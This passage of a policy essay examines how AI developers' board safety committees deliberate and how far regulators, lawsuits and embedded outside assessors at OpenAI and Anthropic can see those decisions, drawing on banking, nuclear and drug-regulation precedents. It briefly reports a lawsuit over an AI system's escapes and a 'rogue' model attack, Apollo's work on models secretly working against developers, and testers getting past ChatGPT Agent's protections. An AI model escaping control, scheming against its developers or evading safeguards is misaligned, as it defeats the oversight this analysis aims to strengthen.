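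Both sides could be partly right, since a company can publish detailed technical reports and still give investigators few internal documents about who knew of the earlier escapes and why testing continued. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to compare the subpoena with everything OpenAI handed over.

A judge may eventually make that comparison. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The state might also obtain directors' records, because Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the PBC, and the SSC's minutes belong to the Foundation. Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable gives the state a reason to ask what warnings, if any, the committee received.

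No court had ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case shortly after Bonta filed it, and no later ruling has turned up. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest nonprofit had already brought a separate suit over the attack in September. OpenAI could therefore face discovery even if it settles with California.

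### How lawyers write minutes with a judge in mind

Directors and their lawyers know about these routes and write minutes with them in mind. Company lawyers generally advise keeping minutes brief and not attributing remarks to individuals, because a blunt remark that made sense in the meeting can look damning years later, after an accident. Secretaries commonly discard their notes once the board has approved the minutes, unless a lawsuit or investigation requires the company to keep them. Directors of a large company can never be certain that their words will stay private, so some of the loss of candour that people fear from openness already exists.

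Lawyers worry even more about automated transcripts. Debevoise's *AI Can Draft Board Minutes—But Should It?* (2025) advises public companies to weigh the risks before letting software record or summarise their board meetings. The software may make mistakes, so the secretary should correct its output before it enters the official record. Circulating a transcript widely could forfeit the privilege for legal advice. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it may also have to preserve transcripts it would otherwise have deleted, and search them for evidence.

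Debevoise suggests that the software may be unsuitable for privileged or highly confidential discussions, though it doesn't tell companies to avoid it altogether. A safety committee's meeting about an unreleased model would often fall into one of those categories. Boards' lawyers will probably object to using cheap transcription to keep fuller records.

Board records with too little detail also put directors at risk. Drawing on the Boeing case, the law firm Weil Gotshal stresses the importance of documenting safety oversight in a form the company can produce to shareholders (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The 2025 law strengthens the incentive to keep such records, because companies with thorough and consistent board records are best placed to use its limits on inspection, according to *Recent Updates on Section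 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). A company without minutes may have to search its emails for substitutes.

The short Larch minutes would do a fair job of protecting the directors from a claim like the one against Boeing's. They establish that a safety committee existed, received a safety assessment and attached conditions to the release. A careful lawyer might still prefer something fuller:

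> The Committee reviewed the evaluation results and asked which version the outside testers had examined. It considered a known gap in a filter, the time needed to close it and limits on access in the meantime. One director favoured delay. The Committee approved the release, subject to those limits.

This version is better evidence that the directors took the risk seriously. But if criminals exploited the gap and a hospital sued, its lawyers would cite the second sentence to show that the company knew about it. A company lawyer more worried about the hospital than about the shareholders would want to delete that sentence. Deleting it might achieve little, because the hospital's lawyers could still obtain the engineer's slide through discovery and use it to prove that the directors knew about the gap. The directors would also have lost their best evidence that they had discussed it.

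## What regulators, auditors and embedded assessors can see

A regulator or an outside assessor could read a board's papers without waiting for a lawsuit, keep the dangerous parts secret and tell everyone else whether the decision looked sound. The cleared reader in the sorted Larch record does this job. Several similar arrangements at AI developers, some created by law and others by agreement, now let outsiders see much of the models, the tests and the staff's documents. We found no arrangement that gives an outsider a routine right to read a board's minutes.

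### What developers must tell governments

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that describe their internal governance practices for making sure staff follow the framework, and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A general description is enough. OpenAI's framework, written partly to meet this requirement, explains that the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but does not include what it recommended about any particular model.

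California's government receives more information than the public does. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These filings are exempt from California's public-records law. The company makes the first judgement about what to report. At OpenAI, response teams sort alerts from automated monitoring, employees, users and the press, then assess whether the law requires a report.

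SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This creates a dated record of warnings that reached the board. The public can't read it, but an investigator trying to find out what directors knew could start there.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Like California's law, it requires companies to report on frameworks and incidents but not to disclose directors' discussions.

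Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, in which an outside party checks the developer's account. What an audit could reveal about a board depends on what the auditor has to establish. The three-sentence minutes would be enough for Larch's developer to pass if the auditor only had to confirm that it had a safety committee that considered the release. To establish whether the committee received accurate information, the auditor would also need the engineer's slide and the directors' papers.

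Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter is more specific about boards than the American laws are. It asks developers to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to give the people responsible adequate resources. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies following the code. The template includes independent external assessments, incident-reporting deadlines that vary with severity, and a review of the framework at least once a year.

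Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, with almost no redactions, that includes its justification for accepting the remaining risk. The public gets summaries where necessary. The full report gives the office a fairly complete account of the company's reasons, though not of its directors' reasons. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request further information to check compliance, which could conceivably include board minutes. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have duties under the Act.

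Some government access is voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with another kind of attack, the testers got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. This information is valuable to a director, but the testers were examining a product, so they did not need to see board papers or ask who had decided it was ready.

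### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text, under which each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
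- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems are fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find

The last item matters most for board deliberation because, under the accord, directors are to receive a report from someone who doesn't work for the managers who normally brief them. A committee that received a critical audit and did nothing would also find it harder to claim that nobody had warned it.

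The auditor, however, examines the controls. The quoted terms don't require the auditor to examine how directors reached a decision, or anyone to publish the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply with the accord even if one's audit were much more thorough than the other's. The companies promised to meet and develop shared standards, which might narrow the difference.

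The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. For now, the most likely penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment, though a company that falsely told customers it was complying could face a claim for deceiving them.

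### OpenAI's embedded assessors, step by step

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its internal models, systems and staff. In September 2026, Altman promised that these assessors would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the accord.

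Each engagement starts with an agreed scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

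The assessors then work on site. OpenAI says they receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, saved versions of models and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and to records of the models' reasoning. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may refuse its requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

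Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and can then go to its executives and the SSC. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the SSC, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Directors will therefore get information about internal models that managers have not selected or rewritten. The arrangement works less well for disputes about the committee itself, because an assessor who wanted to read the SSC's minutes would have to appeal to the people who wrote or approved them.

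Talking to employees is harder than reading files. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

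Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or formal confirmation, before it publishes anything based on a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish the same fact independently. Under a rule like this, if an engineer at Larch's developer told an assessor, "We never showed the committee the miss rate," the assessor could not publish the remark unless the company confirmed it or a document proved it. If the company declined to confirm it, the assessor could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. An attestation rule protects against publishing gossip as fact, but it is most restrictive when a company has kept no document, which is also when an outsider most needs the employee's account.

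Firings at OpenAI may also make employees hesitate to talk. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Mowshowitz, the company had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. He argues that the firings could have a chilling effect whether or not they were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. All three object that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

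Finally, the assessors can publish their findings, with some restrictions. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms say that OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. OpenAI's protocol also provides for a disclosure period. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before the findings were published.

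Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the question closest to board deliberation. An assessor could find that OpenAI's tests are excellent and still not know whether anyone took the results seriously when deciding on a release.

### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic gives one of the same organisations wider access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company can't release all the material relevant to its safety work because some of that material would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

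Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where it does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish.

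Anthropic seems to have moved towards these terms during negotiations. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

An assessment that METR began before this programme gives some idea of what a cleared reader can contribute. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

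The public and private versions of the Risk Report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed the figure was further below two.

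METR could therefore check a published claim against a fuller version of a document that also goes to Anthropic's directors, and tell the public that the difference mattered. But it could not determine from the report alone whether any director had asked about the 1.97 figure.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could list the kinds of evidence it was unable to discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

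The table below compares the main arrangements whose terms are known.

| Arrangement | Who sees unpublished material | How close it comes to the board | What the public gets | Who can withhold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State emergency officials | Employees' warnings go to directors, but not automatically to the state | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | The developer, on the grounds the law permits |
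| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Who oversees risk and why the company accepts it | Summaries where necessary | The developer, in the public version |
| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Auditor reports to a board committee | No publication required | Left to the company and its auditor |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI | Full findings go to the SSC | A report about released models only | OpenAI, through redactions |
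| OpenAI and Apollo | A team of six | No access to board papers announced | Two reports | OpenAI, through redactions or by declining an attestation |
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR employees | Roughly what risk assessment teams can see | Reports on risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic, through narrow redactions, without a veto |

An assessor working under Transluce's terms could probably see the evaluation scores in the Larch record, and perhaps the gap in the filter. An assessor working under METR's terms at Anthropic could also see most of the engineers' documents and might learn that outside testers had examined an older version. Neither set of terms clearly covers the vote or the dissenter's reasons, and METR's exclude the lawyer's advice.

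### Proposals for access to decision records

Several proposals would go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes audits based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Because the definition covers practices as well as systems, an auditor has reason to ask for the records of a release decision, but the definition does not imply that the auditor needs to attend the meeting or read every email between directors.

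METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These conditions would let assessors see more of what happens below board level. Private interviews might reveal what staff had told directors, but the conditions as reported don't mention directors' own papers.

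The most promising plan for examining decisions is an assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027, after their pilot. It would take about eight weeks, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it will include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. Depending on the details, Transluce might be able to follow a bad result from the test to the recommendation and see what management did about it. To follow the result as far as the SSC, Transluce would also need to know which papers the committee received, what it asked for and whether OpenAI complied.

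Banking offers a precedent for this last step. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. American bank examiners routinely read the minutes of boards and their committees, so the comparison supports more access to directors' records than Anthropic has announced. It doesn't support more publication, because banking regulators generally keep their examination findings secret, while METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can.

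### Can the public rely on an assessor's word?

An assessor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially. But an assessor that refuses payment from developers has to rely on donors or other income, and a nonprofit may not be able to afford permanent teams at five developers.

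The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes how researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. Still, AI developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the assessors, which none of the arrangements above requires.

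Developers can capture assessors without paying them. Developers choose who gets in, and an organisation that publishes an awkward report may worry about its next invitation. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and using several organisations makes it harder to silence them all. It also counts in METR's favour that it reported its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which an assessor eager to please could have left out.

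The teams' small size may be a greater problem than their loyalty. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the researchers acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

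A small team can still find serious defects by checking a few decisions thoroughly, provided it chooses them itself. Suppose a developer makes 20 safety decisions in a year and five have a serious defect, such as a missing test result. An assessor who picks four at random has a 72% chance of including at least one of the five. If the company picks the four, it can avoid all the defective ones. The calculation assumes that the assessor would recognise a defect, which requires the complete record of each decision. A small team loses much of this advantage if it is restricted to one training run or an approved list of employees.

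Even a careful assessor may not persuade many people who dislike a decision, because acceptance depends so much on the outcome. An endorsement might also reassure people regardless of how much the assessor had seen. A headline about independent experts reviewing a model would probably sound much the same whether the review took six days or six months.

METR, Apollo and Transluce work under terms that let them describe the limits of their reviews, which partly makes up for what the public can't see. METR put its summary of Anthropic's redactions at the top of its report, so readers know how much they must take on trust. Most people will never read it, but journalists, legislators and rival experts can, and they can press Anthropic about what it removed. Anthropic could also publish the redacted figures once they no longer help competitors, so that anyone could check whether METR had judged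 the evidence well.

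## Ways to open part of the deliberation

Assessors can check a board's account from outside, but directors could also open part of the deliberation themselves. They could explain each release, keep a public register of their interventions, publish their votes, release their minutes after a delay, or hold some meetings in public. Central banks and safety regulators have used versions of nearly all of these for years. They don't have to sell a product, so each precedent needs some adjustment to fit an AI developer.

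### A statement of reasons for every major release

The simplest design is a one- or two-page statement from the board's safety committee, which the company would publish on the day it releases a significantly more capable model. The statement would cover what the directors decided, the evidence that mattered most, the worst weakness they knew of, the alternatives they considered and any conditions they set. The chair would draft it and the other members would approve the text, so that readers get the directors' reasons as well as the executives'. The committee could leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker, but it would have to say so and explain why.

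Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic normally review a release without voting on it. The committee should publish a statement in those cases too, even if it can only report that members read the assessment and asked for nothing more.

The Bank of England faced a similar question about its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who set British interest rates. The MPC used to explain its decisions on the day mainly when it changed policy. The Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, to review its practice. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) objected that a decision not to change policy is itself a choice. He recommended publishing a short explanation and the individual votes as soon as possible after every meeting. He also noticed that members had to be evasive in public for the two weeks before the minutes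 came out. By 2017 the Bank was publishing a summary and the minutes together after each meeting.

The Bank has a motive to explain itself that a company lacks, because interest rates work partly through what people expect the Bank to do next. An AI developer that explains itself may simply lose customers.

For Larch, the committee could publish this:

> The committee allowed Larch's release with limits. Larch completed 31 of 50 hacking tasks, above our threshold of 25 for stronger safeguards. Engineers are working to fix a known weakness in one filter. Until they do, only customers with a verified identity may use the coding tools. Outside testers examined a version three weeks older than this one. We considered waiting and took competition into account.

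A hospital's head of security could learn a good deal from that, and a criminal very little. But it omits the dissent, and "took competition into account" could mean that the rival's launch was a minor factor or the only reason. A committee that has to agree on a text will tend to choose wording that every member can accept, and readers can't tell which disagreements that wording hides.

### A register of delays, conditions and overrides

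It would be hard to tell how often directors intervene from statements about single releases, even honest ones. A register would have one entry for every safety decision that reached the directors, including those where they did nothing. The corporate secretary would keep it, the committee's chair would sign it, and the company would publish it every quarter. The company could list an unannounced model by number for up to six months, so that rivals didn't learn of it from the register.

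The entry for Larch might look like this, with a few more invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Allowed with conditions |
| Delay beyond the date management first proposed | None |
| Requests for evidence that held up the release | None |
| Directors overruled management | No |
| Management rejected its safety staff's advice | No |
| Conditions | Identity checks for the coding tools until the filter meets its target; weekly misuse reports for eight weeks |
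| Status after three months | Filter met its target in week five; committee received all eight reports |

If OpenAI had kept a register like this, people could have learned of the SSC's two requests for delay without a lawsuit and seen them in context.

We found no organisation that publishes quite this kind of register. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian nuclear plants, keeps something similar for internal use. Under the procedure in the NRC's *Voting* (2016), its secretary logs every task that the commissioners give the staff and sends the commissioners' offices a weekly report on overdue ones. The commissioners must approve any extension of a high-priority task, and any extension of more than 90 days for other tasks. Conditions commonly fail because everyone forgets them, and this procedure helps prevent that. An AI developer has more incentive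 than the NRC to neglect its conditions, since they restrict what it can sell, and publishing their status would make neglect more embarrassing.

Managers could keep objections out of the register by withdrawing a model as soon as they sensed that the committee was about to object. Comparing the first proposed release date with the actual one would reveal some of these cases, though managers might respond by leaving dates out of their early papers. A committee that wanted to appear strict could inflate the register by asking for a few short delays that did the company no harm. The numbers would therefore be more useful for raising questions than for ranking companies.

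### Vote records with signed dissents

The NRC also offers the best precedent for publishing votes. It has up to five commissioners, who make most of their decisions in writing. The staff send a paper with a recommendation, and the commissioners usually have ten business days to return a vote sheet. Each commissioner marks "approve", "disapprove", "abstain" or "not participating", and can add reasons and propose changes. The other commissioners see these and can respond. The secretary then drafts a decision from the points that a majority supports, and the commissioners normally have three business days to check it. If the staff's paper can be made public, the agency releases the decision and every commissioner's vote sheet together.

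A majority can't use this process to hide a dissent, because commissioners may release their own votes at any time. The votes must not contain classified or protected security information, or anything else the commissioners consider sensitive. For example, the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers* lists Commissioner Hanson's vote on how long inspectors should stay at one plant with the date 12 June 2025, three months before the full record.

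The public index of these records goes back to 1997, so the practice has lasted. It also extends to security. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2014 Commission Papers* includes individual votes on cyber security at nuclear fuel facilities. Individual voting records tell readers much more than a bare count would. At another agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, vote sheets revealed an apparent dispute between one member and his colleagues about how far the board's jurisdiction reached, according to Exchange Monitor's *Member Sullivan Voted Against Emergency Preparedness Recommendation*.

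Readers of the NRC's archive can't tell whether commissioners write less frankly than they would in private, or how much they settle through their assistants before voting. Commissioners also work full time and have their own staff, whereas a company director works part time and may have nobody to help her write a dissent. A plaintiff's lawyer could later read that dissent aloud in court. The lawyer could probably obtain the minutes through discovery anyway, but a signed dissent would be easier to quote.

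An AI developer could adapt the procedure by publishing the count on the day of the release and the names later, since immediate publication gives directors a reputational reason to hide warnings. Any director who voted against the majority could write up to a page. Security staff could remove only the kinds of secret that the committee had listed in advance, and a cleared reader would settle disputes over the edits. The majority could publish a reply. On the first day, the public would read this about Larch:

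> Three members voted for release and one against. The dissenting member writes: "We could have removed a known weakness by waiting. I heard no argument against waiting except competition."

The invented record contains no reasons from the other three directors, so a right of reply would add new information. They might answer that the identity checks reduced the risk enough to make waiting unnecessary. If they had no good answer, the public would learn that too. The names would be published once the engineers had repaired the filter and the committee had seen eight weeks of misuse figures.

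The Bank of England, by contrast, attributes reasons to named members. When its Monetary Policy Committee voted 5–4 to hold its interest rate in November 2025, Reuters reported that the Bank had set out each member's reasons for the first time. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2025) presented the individual paragraphs as part of a new communications package. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025) records a largely positive reaction from investors and others. But those readers wanted to predict the next rate decision, and they could not know whether members had become more guarded with one another.

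### Minutes or transcripts released after a delay

Warsh's main task was to decide whether the Bank should publish transcripts of MPC meetings. At the time, the committee met over two days. Warsh listened to recordings and found that members questioned one another and tried out ideas on the first day, then each explained which policy he or she preferred and why on the second. He recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day, to protect the discussion, and publish transcripts of the second after five to ten years.

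According to LSE, the case for publishing only the second day drew on research by LSE political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) also supported publishing only the second day, arguing that transcripts make members more formal and less inquisitive, and often lead them to read out prepared statements. This does less damage in a meeting where members mainly explain decisions they have already reached.

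To decide how long to delay publishing transcripts, Warsh considered how long a decision stays relevant. British business cycles had averaged about six years. If transcripts came out in the middle of one, members might stick to their earlier views to avoid looking inconsistent. Members served for about five years on average, so after five to ten years many would still be in public life or at least care about their reputations. He wanted the staff's briefing papers published at the same time, late enough that staff would not "pull their punches".

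The Bank of England settled on an eight-year delay before publishing transcripts. It released its 2015 transcripts in January 2024, according to its *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation*, and now publishes another year's transcripts each January. The redactions are few and mostly protect confidences and security, so the system works administratively. Readers can't tell from the transcripts whether it protected the discussion, because the Bank deliberately kept no recording of the part that Warsh wanted to protect.

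An eight-year delay before publishing board deliberations would be far too long for an AI developer. If the delay is meant to let directors change their minds without having their last vote quoted against them, two years might be enough, because the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Some passages about biological risks would need to stay confidential much longer.

Warsh might have opposed this design for a company. He advised against publishing transcripts of board meetings at the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers. That board relied on confidential information about particular firms and worked by consensus, and he thought publication could undermine its decisions. A safety committee that discusses one unreleased model with its engineers looks more like that board than like the MPC.

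The authority's position only partly resembles an AI developer's. The authority was protecting other firms' secrets, while a developer would mostly be publishing its own. Warsh also thought the authority was accountable in other ways, because its chief executive regularly answered questions in Parliament and it published a detailed annual report. An AI developer's directors have no such routine. Warsh's argument is a good reason to redact heavily and to publish minutes rather than transcripts, but a weaker reason to publish nothing.

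The Bank of England's Court, its equivalent of a company board, is a closer precedent for publishing minutes. Since May 2013 the Court has published its minutes about six weeks after each meeting. It at first resisted releasing older minutes, and Financial Planning Today's *Select committee MPs criticise Bank for failing to provide minutes* quotes its chairman as worried about making records of private meetings public. In January 2015 the Bank released the minutes from the 2007–09 financial crisis, with about 3% of the text removed (Bank of England, 2015).

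The minutes were damaging, mostly because they showed how little the directors had done. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the parliamentary committee that had asked for them, concluded that the Bank "did not have a board worthy of the name". The International Business Times quotes his complaint that even when individual directors asked questions, the executives usually presented a unified front. In City AM's *Bank of England minutes*, he also describes how the executives first told the Court that the arrangements for handling a crisis were working well, and before long told it that they were unworkable, without fully explaining what had changed. Finding this change required reading the minutes of more than one meeting.

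The minutes didn't prove that the directors were negligent. The Bank pointed out that the Court of that period was too large, that several members had standing conflicts of interest, and that the Bank had no responsibility for supervising banks. Those facts about a board are also useful to know. The Court normally discussed its business first in a committee of outside directors, so publishing only its own minutes would have left out part of the deliberation. The Bank also released records of related meetings, and an AI developer with overlapping boards would need to do the same.

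Two years after the release of Larch, the public might read:

> The filter missed 9 in 100 requests that a user had split across several conversations. Engineers expected to repair it in about four weeks. Management reported that a rival might launch in three. Members asked about the consequences of a month's delay and how quickly staff could switch Larch off. One member favoured waiting for the repair. The committee approved the release, subject to conditions.

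Readers could now judge whether a gap of that size justified waiting. They would also know the rival's expected launch date, which would make "took competition into account" in the earlier statement easier to interpret.

### General policy in public, the model in private

Under the last design, the committee would meet in public twice a year, and before any major change to the safety framework, to discuss questions such as how much risk is acceptable and whether a rival's plans can ever justify an early release. The company would publish the agenda and papers a week before each meeting and a recording afterwards. The committee would consider particular models in closed session.

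Someone has to decide what counts as general policy. At the NRC, the commissioners can close a meeting only by a vote. The commission's rules, as FindLaw reproduces them, require the secretary to record each commissioner's vote, forbid proxy votes, and give the agency one day to post a written copy of the vote online. A safety committee could follow the same rules, so that the public would at least know when it had closed a session and which members had voted to close it.

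The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opens deliberation on individual drugs as well as on general policy. For difficult decisions about a new drug, it often convenes an advisory committee of outside experts. The drug's maker and FDA staff publish briefing papers, with trade secrets removed, and the experts question both parties in public. Patients and others can also speak. The experts then vote simultaneously so that nobody can follow a senior colleague's lead. Afterwards, they explain their votes aloud.

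The advice of the FDA's advisory committees doesn't bind the agency. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted against accepting the one favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug the following June because the drug cleared plaques from the brain, a reason the agency had not asked the committee to consider. Three members resigned. The public session had not changed the outcome, but it let anyone see that the agency had departed from its experts' advice and ask why.

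Unlike the members of such a committee, a developer's directors are responsible for the decision and for the company. It is easier to be frank in public about someone else's product. A panel of outsiders could play the experts' role, but the public would then see the panel's deliberation instead of the board's.

Clinical trials provide a model for the closed part. A data monitoring board is a small group of independent experts who review the results while a trial is running and can recommend stopping it. The experts usually meet the trial's sponsor in an open session, then discuss the results in a closed one, because leaked early results could distort the rest of the trial. Their charter sets out in advance what they will see, how they will decide and whom they must tell. Researchers often publish the charter with the trial's results.

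The main advantage of a charter is that the company publishes its rules for disclosure before it knows which decisions will embarrass it. This makes it harder to favour the flattering cases than if the company chose what to reveal case by case.

A board that deliberates in private also needs a way to report concerns outside the company without going through management. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board told the company and federal health agencies that it was concerned the figure might be based on outdated data, and one of the agencies made this public within a day. AstraZeneca soon published a revised figure of 76%. The board had prompted the correction of a public claim while keeping its deliberations private. But it was independent of the company and could report to government agencies, whereas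 a developer's safety committee is part of the company whose claim it would be correcting.

For Larch, the public would have heard the directors debate, months before the decision, whether a competitor's launch is a good reason to accept a known gap. On the day of the decision, the public would see only a notice that the committee had voted to meet in private about one model. Anyone could compare the release conditions with the policy, but they could not tell whether directors who had argued for patience in March still did so in June.

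### What reformers have asked of AI boards

Most proposals aimed at AI developers concern powers and membership more than deliberation. The most detailed request for disclosure comes from Not For Private Gain, which listed eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission:

- how OpenAI interprets "safety and security"
- when and how the SSC has used its authority
- what money, staff and access to technology the SSC has, with some figures that people can track over time
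- how and when the SSC learned of security incidents, and what it did about them
- how directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers
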